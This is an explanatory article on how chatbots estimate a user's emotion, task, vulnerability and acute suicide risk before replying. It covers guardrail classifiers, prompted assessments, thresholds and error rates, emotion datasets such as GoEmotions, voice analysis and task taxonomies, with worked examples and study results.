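# How chatbots detect emotion, vulnerability and safety risk before they reply

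## What an input-analysis stage does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which generate a reply piece by piece from the conversation so far. Many chatbots also have an input-analysis stage, which uses the user's message and some of its context to estimate how the person feels, what they want done, whether they are more easily harmed than most users, and whether anyone is in danger now. The system can then switch to another model, add guidance to the model's instructions, display a crisis line or alert a human.

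Most input at this stage is harmless. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used company data from some months earlier to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. Combining the two figures gives roughly one user in a thousand.

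Chatbots reacted to emotional words long before they could estimate anything from them. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and repeating parts of it back. If a user typed that they were depressed, ELIZA replied with sympathy because the word matched a rule. Decades later, mental-health apps such as Woebot and Wysa led people through prepared exercises. Scripted bots of this kind commonly watched for crisis keywords and responded to a match with helpline details, but keyword lists tend to miss distress that users express only indirectly. People later brought their distress to general chatbots, which nobody had designed for it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe these chatbots as the default AI therapist for many people in crisis in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit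 Partnership on AI.

### One message through the system

Suppose a user writes, "I can't do this any more, just help me finish the letter." The user may be leaving a job or a marriage, a novelist stuck on a chapter, or someone writing a suicide note. The message alone is not enough to determine which, so the input-analysis stage needs more information.

Saltz and Leibowicz list the possible units of analysis: a single turn (one message), the whole conversation, several conversations over time, the account, and signals from outside the product. For the letter, the earlier turns probably matter most. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, used a language model to label users' messages after the fact. Its instructions required the model to read the four previous turns first, because they can reveal what the distress is about and whether the user is playing a role. Earlier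 turns also matter in live use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. ChatGPT can also draw on short safety notes from previous chats.

Account data provide weaker background evidence. OpenAI estimates whether someone is under 18 from the account's age, the hours when the user is usually active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

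The table below follows the message through two different histories. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Estimate | After complaints about a manager and questions about notice periods | After remarks about being a burden and saying goodbye to family |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Exhausted, angry | Sad, hopeless |
| Task type | Practical writing help | Unclear: perhaps a farewell letter |
| Vulnerability | Little evidence | Isolated, has told nobody else |
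| Acute risk (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Real systems express these estimates in different forms. Mind Companion, a therapy avatar for use under a clinician's supervision, scores each message for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Nobody cares about me", which might score 0.6 for sadness, 0.3 each for anger and fear, and 0.1 or less for the rest. Such scores describe affect, the person's emotional state, which is a poor measure of danger. Someone resigning from a miserable job may sound more upset than someone who has calmly decided to die.

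Task type is the least certain of the four for this message, since "help me finish" fits every reading. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as cases where the user's intent is unclear. Vulnerability is broader than a diagnosis. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to a combination of the user's condition, the content of the exchange, the user's developing relationship with the system, and the product's design, such as persistent memory or constant availability. On this view, a person's vulnerability can change from one conversation to the next, which is a reason to estimate it each time instead of permanently labeling the account.

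Acute risk usually has the most direct effect on what happens next. Anian, a support system for people during pregnancy and after birth, shows the step from estimate to decision in full. Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, describe separate layers for emotion, for themes such as isolation or self-blame, for safety risk and for the choice of support. Safety rules run first. If the user speaks instead of typing, a speech service supplies a second safety reading, and the system keeps the higher of the two:

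S = max(S_local, S_external)

Here S_local comes from the words and S_external from the speech analysis. Suppose the letter message is rated moderate risk for its words and low risk for the speaker's calm voice. The result is moderate, so the system blocks the language model's ordinary reply and shows the user fixed safety text and a prompt to seek human support. If the result is low or no risk, the model may answer. The rule stops a calm voice from cancelling alarming words, but it also lets through every false alarm from either source, which its designers accept.

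Other products respond less drastically. ChatGPT can pass a message that shows signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, as OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Claude's website can show a crisis banner while the conversation continues.

### Three arrangements

The three main places to put the analysis are a separate classifier, a prompted assessment that feeds the reply, and the main model. The choice affects how independent the check is, how long the user waits and what each message costs.

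A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, usually by giving a score for each one. A classifier that checks messages against a safety policy is called a guardrail model. It can run before the main model, as in Anian, or beside it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes both options. By default, the check runs in parallel to minimize delay, but the main model may already have generated text or used tools by the time the check flags a message. A blocking check finishes before the main model starts, which avoids that waste but adds the check's running time to every message. A parallel check is good enough for showing a crisis banner, but it is less suitable for stopping a reply from reaching the user, unless the system holds the reply until the check finishes.

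Small classifiers run quickly and need little computing power, but they are hard to adapt. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining it. A larger reasoning model can work from the written policy at the moment of use, but it is slower and needs more computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. It also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a reasoning model.

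The main benefit of a separate classifier is independence, and Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, provides some evidence of its value. Ash's classifier monitors the user's text without access to the conversational model's internal state or outputs, and the conversational model has its own training in handling risk. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but in 77 of them the conversational model had given crisis resources anyway. In one conversation, the user explained a private code for self-harm and later used only the code. The classifier did not flag the coded messages, but the conversational model recognised them and offered help.

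So using two detectors that miss different cases can help, at least when the model catches what the classifier misses. The main audit doesn't show how often the reverse happens, because clinicians reviewed only sessions that the classifier had missed. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data.

In a prompted assessment, a language model reads the conversation under instructions to assess it, and its written answer becomes part of what the replying model sees. *EthicMind* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that does this at every turn. One prompted pass produces a risk category, a short description of the user's emotion and a few rules of thumb for the situation. A planning step turns these into a strategy, and the system bases its reply on both the assessment and the strategy. For the letter,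 the assessment might be that the user is worn out, the letter's purpose is unclear and the chatbot should ask before drafting, which is more than a score alone can convey.

This arrangement needs no additional training, and a developer can change it by editing a prompt. It is slower and costs more per message because it produces an assessment and a plan before the reply. The assessment is also less independent when the same underlying model writes the reply, since anything the model misses will be missing from both. The evidence of benefit is modest. With GPT-4o as the base model, EthicMind's overall score rose from 7.60 to 7.90. GPT-4o was also the main language model grading the conversations in place of human raters, and another language model played the user.

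Mind Companion avoids the wait by running four prompted analyses, including one for emotion and one for safety, while the model writes its reply. The results therefore reach the model one turn late. If the letter message were the first sign of trouble, the model would write its reply without the assessment of that message, although a crisis result would end the conversation and show emergency numbers once it arrived.

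In the third arrangement, the developer trains the main model to detect distress and adapt its reply, without a separate assessment. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to shift to supportive language when someone writes about wanting to hurt themselves, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. The cost is mostly in training, and no second model adds delay or expense during use. The model can also interpret the letter message in light of everything else in the conversation that it has in view.

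When the same model detects risk and writes the reply, a single failure can spoil both. There is also no score to log or adjust unless the developer adds a separate output. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange, so a model that rightly pointed to a hotline early on might later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

Many products combine these arrangements. Claude's website has a trained model, a system prompt with standing instructions on sensitive conversations, and a separate classifier that triggers the banner. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about self-harm for a slower reasoning model to review, sometimes while the conversation continues. Part of that review covers the chatbot's output, not the user's input. In several of these systems, the analysis overlaps with the reply instead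 of strictly preceding it, and its result may come too late to shape the reply.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

However a developer arranges the stage, the system turns a classifier's score into a decision by acting when the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the letter message triggers a safety response in the second history above, where it scores 0.85, but not in the first, where it scores 0.05. A score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of danger only if someone has checked that about 85 of every 100 messages with such a score turn out to be risky.

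Take 100 messages of which 10 are truly risky, far more than a general chatbot would see. A made-up classifier sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly risky | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- Recall is the share of truly risky messages that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
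- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly risky: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more messages, both risky and harmless. Suppose it now flags 9 of the 10 risky messages and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. Recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 30%, while precision drops to 25%, so three in four flags are false alarms. In 2025 OpenAI began tuning its thresholds after finding that some content had not been blocked because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

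Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flags anything would get 90 of 100 right, one more than the classifier in the table. Wang and colleagues therefore put recall for moderate and high risk ahead of overall accuracy because, they reasoned, a missed case may do more harm than a false alarm. Their safety rules reached 100% recall for high risk on 233 test samples, but the samples covered scenarios defined in advance, and the researchers warn against expecting no misses in real use.

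Figures from real conversations are harder to get because someone has to determine which ones were truly risky. For the Ash audit, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated systems' results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6. The LLM judge used by Stamatis and colleagues in the audit had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594. Its recall was therefore 100%, its false positive rate 0.8% and its precision 55%. With only six true cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%.

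## Recognising emotion in text and voice

Before a system can estimate how a user feels, its developer has to choose how the system will express that estimate. The usual options are a short list of basic emotions, a longer list, numerical scales, or a description in ordinary words.

Short lists of emotions mostly go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people everywhere share a few basic emotions. Datasets in this tradition tend to use six: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Longer lists allow finer distinctions. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses 27 emotions plus a neutral label, partly because joy is the only positive emotion among Ekman's six. Emotion can also be rated on scales instead of named. The best-known pair is valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited.

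The table shows an invented output in each form for the message "I can't do this any more, just help me finish the letter."

| Form | Possible output | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | Sadness | The exhaustion, and how strong the feeling is |
| Longer list | Sadness, disappointment, annoyance | The exhaustion again, and what the feelings are about |
| Scales from 1 to 5 | Valence 1.8, arousal 2.3 | Which unpleasant feeling it is, since grief and shame could score alike |
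| Free text | "Worn out and ready to give up on something" | Less of the meaning, but software can't easily compare it with a threshold |

Even the long list has no labels for exhaustion, hopelessness or loneliness, though these would presumably be useful in a chatbot for people in distress. Demszky and colleagues tried "heartbroken", "indifference" and "calmness" in pilot rounds but dropped them because raters seldom chose them, confused them with other labels or couldn't detect them reliably in text.

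Developers can reduce these losses by scoring the strength of each emotion, as Mind Companion does. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) takes a similar approach and separately tests whether a model recognises that an emotion is absent. Further training on labelled examples improved both abilities, although disgust and surprise remained the hardest to score. Free text preserves the most detail and suits prompted assessments like EthicMind's.

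### Training a text classifier

Researchers still test new text classifiers on GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,009 English comments from the discussion site Reddit, nearly all a sentence or two long. Three people labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. They saw each comment without its author, its forum or the comment it answered.

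At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that a comment's raters all chose the same emotion in only 13.6% of cases.

To train their classifier, Demszky and colleagues first discarded any label that only one rater had chosen, which left 93% of the comments. They used 80% of these for training, 10% for adjusting the set-up and 10% for the final test. They started from BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English, and added a layer that gives each of the 28 labels a number z. A standard function turns each number into a probability:

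p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Each label has its own probability, so a comment can count as both surprised and amused. Training then changes the model's internal weights to reduce the total error over all the labels:

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the raters chose the label and 0 if they did not. For a label that applies, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes change the model most. About four passes through the training data were enough, and more made the model fit the training comments too closely.

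The usual score for such a classifier is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier can't score well by labelling everything sad. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. BERT's macro-F1 on GoEmotions was 0.46, and the table shows how much F1 varied between labels. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

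| Emotion | Rater agreement (kappa) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Nervousness | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gratitude is easy to detect because people who feel it usually write "thanks". Grief is rare in the data, with one example for every thirty of admiration, and people often express it indirectly. The classifier never identified grief correctly. It found most of the sad comments, but 62% of the comments it labelled sad were not sad according to the raters.

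Some of these errors would matter little in a chatbot. BERT tended to confuse grief with sadness and nervousness with fear, and a gentle reply suits both emotions in each pair. Macro-F1 rose to 0.64 when Demszky and colleagues merged the labels into Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, and to 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. A developer who only wants to adjust the tone of a reply may do better with these broader labels.

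### What newer models can do

Scores on the full GoEmotions list have risen modestly. A fine-tuned model in *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached 0.55. In *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026), a small classifier reached 0.60 using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from Google's Gemini. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement among the people who labelled the data, since no model can match conflicting labels.

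Scores from different tests are hard to compare. GPT-4o scored 0.81 in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025), but that test used only six emotions, all equally common. Real chats contain many neutral messages and few that express fear.

A developer also has to choose between training a classifier and asking a language model what emotion a message expresses. The best recent comparison, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026), tested both approaches on joy, sadness, anger and fear, using ten social-media datasets in five languages. The three best systems without task-specific training, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, averaged about 0.01 macro-F1 below a classifier trained on the dataset being tested. The test sets were too small to rule out a gap of 0.04 or 0.05, and on individual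 datasets either approach could score as much as 0.22 higher than the other.

Few chatbot developers have thousands of their own users' messages labelled for emotion, so most would probably use a classifier trained on other data. The three systems beat such classifiers by 8 to 15 points. Two of the three systems were decision models, which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. OpenAI's decision service performed as well as GPT-6 Luna, the model it runs on, in a fifth of the median time, which is useful for a check that has to finish before the reply starts.

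But the test by Piccolo and colleagues left out messages that express no emotion, which are the most common kind in ordinary use. Their systems had no neutral option, so the results can't show how often a model would find sadness or anger in a request for a spreadsheet formula. The researchers also removed texts with several of the four emotions.

Inoshita and colleagues had four smaller language models label the emotion in 2,000 GoEmotions comments, collecting 40 answers per comment from each model. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all chose disapproval more often than the human raters did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama also chose neutral 12 to 14 points less often, while Qwen3-8B chose it too often. A chatbot using one of the first three models might apologise to people who were never annoyed.

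The models' answers were also a poor guide to how much human raters disagreed. Inoshita and colleagues measured how widely each model's 40 answers varied and compared this with the disagreement among raters. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, against 0.47 for an older model trained on GoEmotions. A prompted model may therefore give the same answer every time to a message that would divide human readers. The study included none of the strongest models of 2026, and larger models might do better.

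### The classifiers that OpenAI and MIT ran over ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked in chatbot conversations for signs that a list of emotions doesn't cover, such as whether someone has come to depend on the chatbot. They used 25 classifiers, each a prompt that had a language model answer a question with yes, no or unsure.

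The system first ran five broad classifiers, for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one returned yes, the system ran the narrower classifiers linked to it. Twelve of these checked the user's messages for signs such as seeking support, sharing problems or being distressed when the chatbot was unavailable. Six checked the chatbot's messages for behaviour such as using pet names, and two checked exchanges between the user and the chatbot. Running the broad classifiers first saved a great deal of computing, but the system never ran the narrow ones on conversations that the broad ones had missed.

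The prompts instructed the model to ignore the contents of any story the user wanted help writing, and allowed it to answer no when a message was too short to judge. Both rules reduce false alarms, although the second could cause the model to miss distress expressed in very few words.

Phang and colleagues did only limited validation of their classifiers. They checked each one against a small set of internal examples and published no accuracy figures. They also compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 users who wrote mostly in English. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This supports using the classifiers to compare groups of people, as Phang and colleagues did, but it is weak evidence that the result for any one conversation is right.

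When the system checked messages one by one, long conversations were also more likely to be flagged by mistake, because one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, a conversation with 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Phang and colleagues tried correcting for length, which lowered the figures for the heaviest users but did not change the overall pattern.

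That pattern varied widely between users. The main analysis covered over 3 million conversations and concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

In a trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found the most emotional cues in the text group. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, by contrast, most classifiers responded to voice conversations three to ten times as often as to typed ones. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The comparison doesn't cover tone of voice, because the classifiers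 worked from transcripts of the heavy users' voice chats.

### What a voice adds

Speech carries information that a transcript loses. "I'm fine" can sound cheerful, or slow, quiet and flat. The main cues are pitch (how high the voice is and how much it moves), pace (speed and pauses) and energy (roughly, loudness). Anger and excitement both tend to make speech higher, faster and louder, so these cues reveal arousal better than valence (how pleasant a feeling is). Text reveals valence better than arousal. For the four models that Inoshita and colleagues tested on a second dataset, correlations with human ratings were 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal. In principle, speech and text should therefore complement each other.

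Older speech systems cut a recording into short slices, measured pitch, energy and similar features in each, and passed the measurements to a classifier. Newer ones start with a model such as wav2vec2, which has learned general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled speech, and train it further on recordings labelled with emotions. Some chatbots process sound directly, as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode did when Phang and colleagues studied it. The older Standard Voice Mode converted speech to text first, so the language model never received the speaker's tone. Transcription can also introduce wrong words. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a prompting method designed to help models detect emotion despite these errors.

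Published accuracy figures for speech are often high, but many come from actors performing set emotions. *MAJIC* (2026) reports that one leading method was about 85% accurate for professional actors and 65% for untrained speakers. The accuracy of another method, which combined sound with the words, fell from 88% to 44%. The actors' pitch and jitter (tiny irregularities in a voice's vibration) varied over a much wider range, so they gave the classifier more cues than ordinary speakers did.

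The figures for actors may themselves be too high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) retested seven published set-ups with no speaker appearing in both the training and test recordings. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The models had largely learned to recognise the speakers, which helps when the test reuses actors from the training recordings but not when a chatbot hears a new user, as it almost always does.

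Natural recordings are also difficult because they contain background noise, many different speakers and mostly neutral or weakly expressed emotion, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026). *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) found minimal gains when models trained on acted emotion were adjusted to natural emotion while in use. In one of its datasets, scripted speech was subtler than improvised speech, so the difference between acted and natural emotion doesn't always run in the same direction, and developers can't simply correct for it.

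Accuracy also varies widely between speakers, which an average score doesn't show. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), a strong model's recall, averaged over the emotions, exceeded 0.5 for about 60% of speakers and 0.75 for fewer than 10%. When any of the model's top three guesses could count as correct, recall exceeded 0.75 for more than 85% of speakers. But three possible emotions, such as anger, disgust and contempt, give a chatbot much less to act on than a single answer.

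On this evidence, tone of voice adds little to the words, and using it is also more legally sensitive in the European Union. Anian's rule that voice can raise a risk rating but never lower it seems about right.

### Does expression reveal feeling?

These scores all measure agreement with labels that people assigned. In GoEmotions, for instance, raters judged which emotions a writer had expressed, and nobody asked the writers what they felt.

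The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has made the best-known case against treating emotional expression and felt emotion as the same. She argues that an emotion has no fixed pattern in the face, voice or body, and that the brain constructs it from bodily sensations, the situation and concepts a person has learned. The same emotion can therefore look different on different occasions. In a 2019 review, Barrett and four colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

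Defenders of emotion categories reply that people recognise them with some consistency. Alan Cowen, a co-author of *GoEmotions*, has found that listeners in two cultures can distinguish 12 emotions from tone of voice. *GoEmotions* likewise found that raters' judgements statistically distinguished all 27 of its emotions. Both findings show that observers share a set of categories, but Barrett could accept this and still argue that observers may be wrong about what a person feels. Her evidence on faces doesn't transfer neatly to chatbots, because a scowl is more ambiguous than "I'm furious", although people can also write things they don't feel.

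A fairer test for text is to ask the writers what they felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social-media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts using the GoEmotions list. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Against the writers' labels, the models' majority vote had a macro-F1 of 0.40. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

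So the models did better than people, but neither did well. The long list of emotions somewhat understates their performance, because choosing joy when the writer chose excitement counts as an error. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. But Li and colleagues asked the writers which emotions their posts expressed, so even this test doesn't measure what they felt. Some writers chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

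*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similar mismatches in customer-service chats, which are closer to a chatbot's work. Some customers reported annoyance in messages that outside readers labelled neutral, and the readers sometimes saw desire in messages where the customer reported no emotion.

Several ordinary habits of speech help to explain such results:

- Sarcasm reverses the surface meaning. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance.
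- Understatement removes the emotional words altogether. Inoshita and colleagues found that models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love. For nervousness, the correlation with human labels was at most 0.13. Someone who writes "bit of a rough week" after a bereavement gives a model very little to detect.
- Quoted speech puts one person's feelings into another's message. In "My sister keeps saying she hates her life", the despair belongs to the sister, while the user may be worried, or tired of hearing it.

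Context helps with all of these. *Emo Pillars* cites earlier research showing that more labels fit a GoEmotions comment when readers lack its context. A chatbot usually has the earlier turns of the conversation, which GoEmotions raters lacked. For quoted speech, it would also help to know which words express the emotion, so that a system could trace them to the person who said them. *SEER* (2025) tests whether language models can find those exact words. Where human readers would still disagree, a developer can keep both readings instead of forcing one label, and the chatbot can ask the user.

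The practical reply to Barrett's objection is that a chatbot often doesn't need to know what someone feels. If a customer writes an irritable message about a missing refund, a short, direct answer without jokes is appropriate whether they are furious or just tired. People often adjust to strangers in the same way. A mistake does little harm, and the user can correct it in the next message.

That argument works for choosing a tone because the decision is small and easy to reverse. It is much weaker when a system stores "anxious" as a fact about the user, or treats a calm message as a sign that someone is safe. People hide distress for many reasons, and cultures differ in how openly they show it. A change over several messages can sometimes reveal distress that is not apparent in a single message.

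## Working out what kind of task the user has brought

An emotion classifier would give the sentence "I don't want to be alive any more" much the same scores wherever it appeared, and a crisis-keyword list would match it every time. But what the sentence reveals about the user depends on why they typed it, as in these five invented cases.

| What the user brings | Who may be at risk | Fitting response |
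|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks whether the line suits a character in chapter nine | Probably nobody | Comment on the line and the scene |
| Someone has just received the words from a friend and asks how to reply | The friend, perhaps now | Help the user ask the friend directly about suicide, stay in contact and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate |
| A nurse asks how to follow up after a patient said it | The patient | Explain how clinicians assess suicide risk, and mention the ward's procedure for urgent concerns |
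| A user playing a defeated king says it to the chatbot's character | Unclear | Continue if the scene is plainly fictional, otherwise pause it and ask how the user is |
| The user says it about their own life | The user | Respond warmly, ask whether they are in danger now and offer crisis support |

A fixed message with a helpline number would suit the last user and might help the friend, but would be no use to the novelist or the nurse. Task type changes how strongly the words count as evidence about the person typing them, but it can't replace the risk estimate, since a novelist can also be suicidal.

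### Fiction, role-play and disclosure

Fiction is usually easier to recognise than role-play, because the user asks for text about somebody else. In role-play the user speaks as the character, so a line can match a real disclosure word for word. Earlier turns may show that the user is playing a part, through a character's name, an invented setting or an agreement to play a scene. Some people still put their own feelings into a part, so a chatbot should lower its risk estimate for a fictional frame but keep checking.

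Role-play is more common on some products than on others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that games and role-play accounted for only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the year to June 2025. In the Replika conversations that *When Chatbots Accommodate* examined, role-play made up roughly three in ten of the chatbot's replies, although a few very long conversations dominate that figure. A first-person line about dying is therefore more ambiguous on a companion app than on a general chatbot, so a developer can't simply move a classifier from one to the other.

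### Categories from studies of ordinary use

The usual way to classify tasks is with a taxonomy, a fixed list of defined categories. Chatterji and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, had a language model label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. The model chose from 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven groups. Practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information each made up about 24% by mid-2025. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% over the year.

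The seven groups are too broad for safety work. Role-play and personal reflection both fall under self-expression, so the group label can't distinguish a user playing a king from a user who wants to die. The 24 categories do distinguish them, but people find it hard to apply such fine categories consistently. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, reports that human annotators who labelled 149 public conversations by topic agreed with a kappa of only 0.46.

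Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by the kind of output the user wanted:

- Asking means seeking information or advice (49% of messages).
- Doing means requesting a piece of work, such as an email or some code (40%).
- Expressing means neither asking for information nor requesting a task (11%).

The labelling model saw up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers give the example of "10 more", which makes sense only if the model can see the earlier request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Phang and colleagues instead used one model to summarise the conversation in a sentence and a smaller model to assign the summary to one of 15 topics. This takes little compute, but a one-sentence summary of a long conversation about tax could easily omit a single remark about despair.

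Anthropic's taxonomy is narrower because the company was studying emotional uses of Claude. It defines affective conversations as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as counselling, coaching or companionship. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that these conversations made up 2.9% of use, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

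The study's appendix gives the labelling prompts. Using one prompt, Claude first screened out content creation, such as cover letters and stories, unless the user was acting out the story with Claude. Using another, it selected every type of affective conversation that applied. Claude agreed with human raters on 93.9% of the screening decisions and 84.3% of the types. These percentages include agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for.

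The screen suited a study of emotional conversations, but a safety system that copied it would drop a suicidal user's short story before checking it for risk. The message "I can't do this any more, just help me finish the letter" could be kept or dropped, because Anthropic's prompt counts work documents as content creation but not a personal letter to a friend.

### Routers that judge difficulty

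Some chatbots also classify tasks in live use, mainly to save time and money. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a request seemed to need it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said the router's choice depended on the complexity of the request and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this".

*RouterArena* (2025) compared routers on easy, medium and hard questions. Most exceeded 89% accuracy on easy questions, but accuracy on hard ones was often below 10%. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level and cost much more. Some routers cost far more on hard questions than on easy ones. Others cost almost the same on both, which suggests they were poor at recognising difficulty.

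OpenAI removed the router for users of its Free and Go plans after four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025). These users then got a fast model unless they selected a reasoning model. By March 2026, automatic switching was an optional setting for paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that lets paying users choose how much the model thinks, although business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically. A drawback of manual choice is that even users who know about the different models often can't tell which one suits their question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

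Difficulty is a poor guide to what an emotional message needs. "I don't want to be alive any more" is short and contains no complex problem to solve, so a router based only on complexity would probably leave it with the fast model. ChatGPT uses a separate system to route distressed messages, which OpenAI began testing in September 2025, according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

### The audit of AI companions

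*When Chatbots Accommodate* uses categories closer to those a safety system needs. It examined about 47,000 turns from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash assigned each user message to one of five categories.

| Category | What counts | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---:|
| Externally caused distress | Distress caused by another person, an event or the chatbot itself | 18.9% |
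| Internal distress | Distress from the user's own mind, body or actions | 5.4% |
| Help-seeking | Asking for or accepting help with a personal problem | 7.0% |
| Belief | A sincere general view of the world or human nature | 2.2% |
| Not vulnerable | Ordinary talk, factual questions, and role-play without real distress | 66.6% |

Gemini read the four previous turns and had to choose exactly one category. Self-doubt counted as external distress if the context showed that a partner or a house move had caused it. Venting without a request didn't count as help-seeking, but accepting an exercise the chatbot had offered did. Statements about fictional characters or their world were "not vulnerable". For a reply such as "Yes" or "nothing", Gemini had to work out the meaning from earlier turns. Four turns were usually enough, since more than 95% of the labels stayed the same when the researchers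 extended the context to 8, 12 or 16 turns.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand. Gemini agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.70 and 0.59, compared with 0.66 between the two researchers). These figures combine labels for users' messages and chatbots' replies. For users' messages alone, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same category as Gemini 86.5% of the time.

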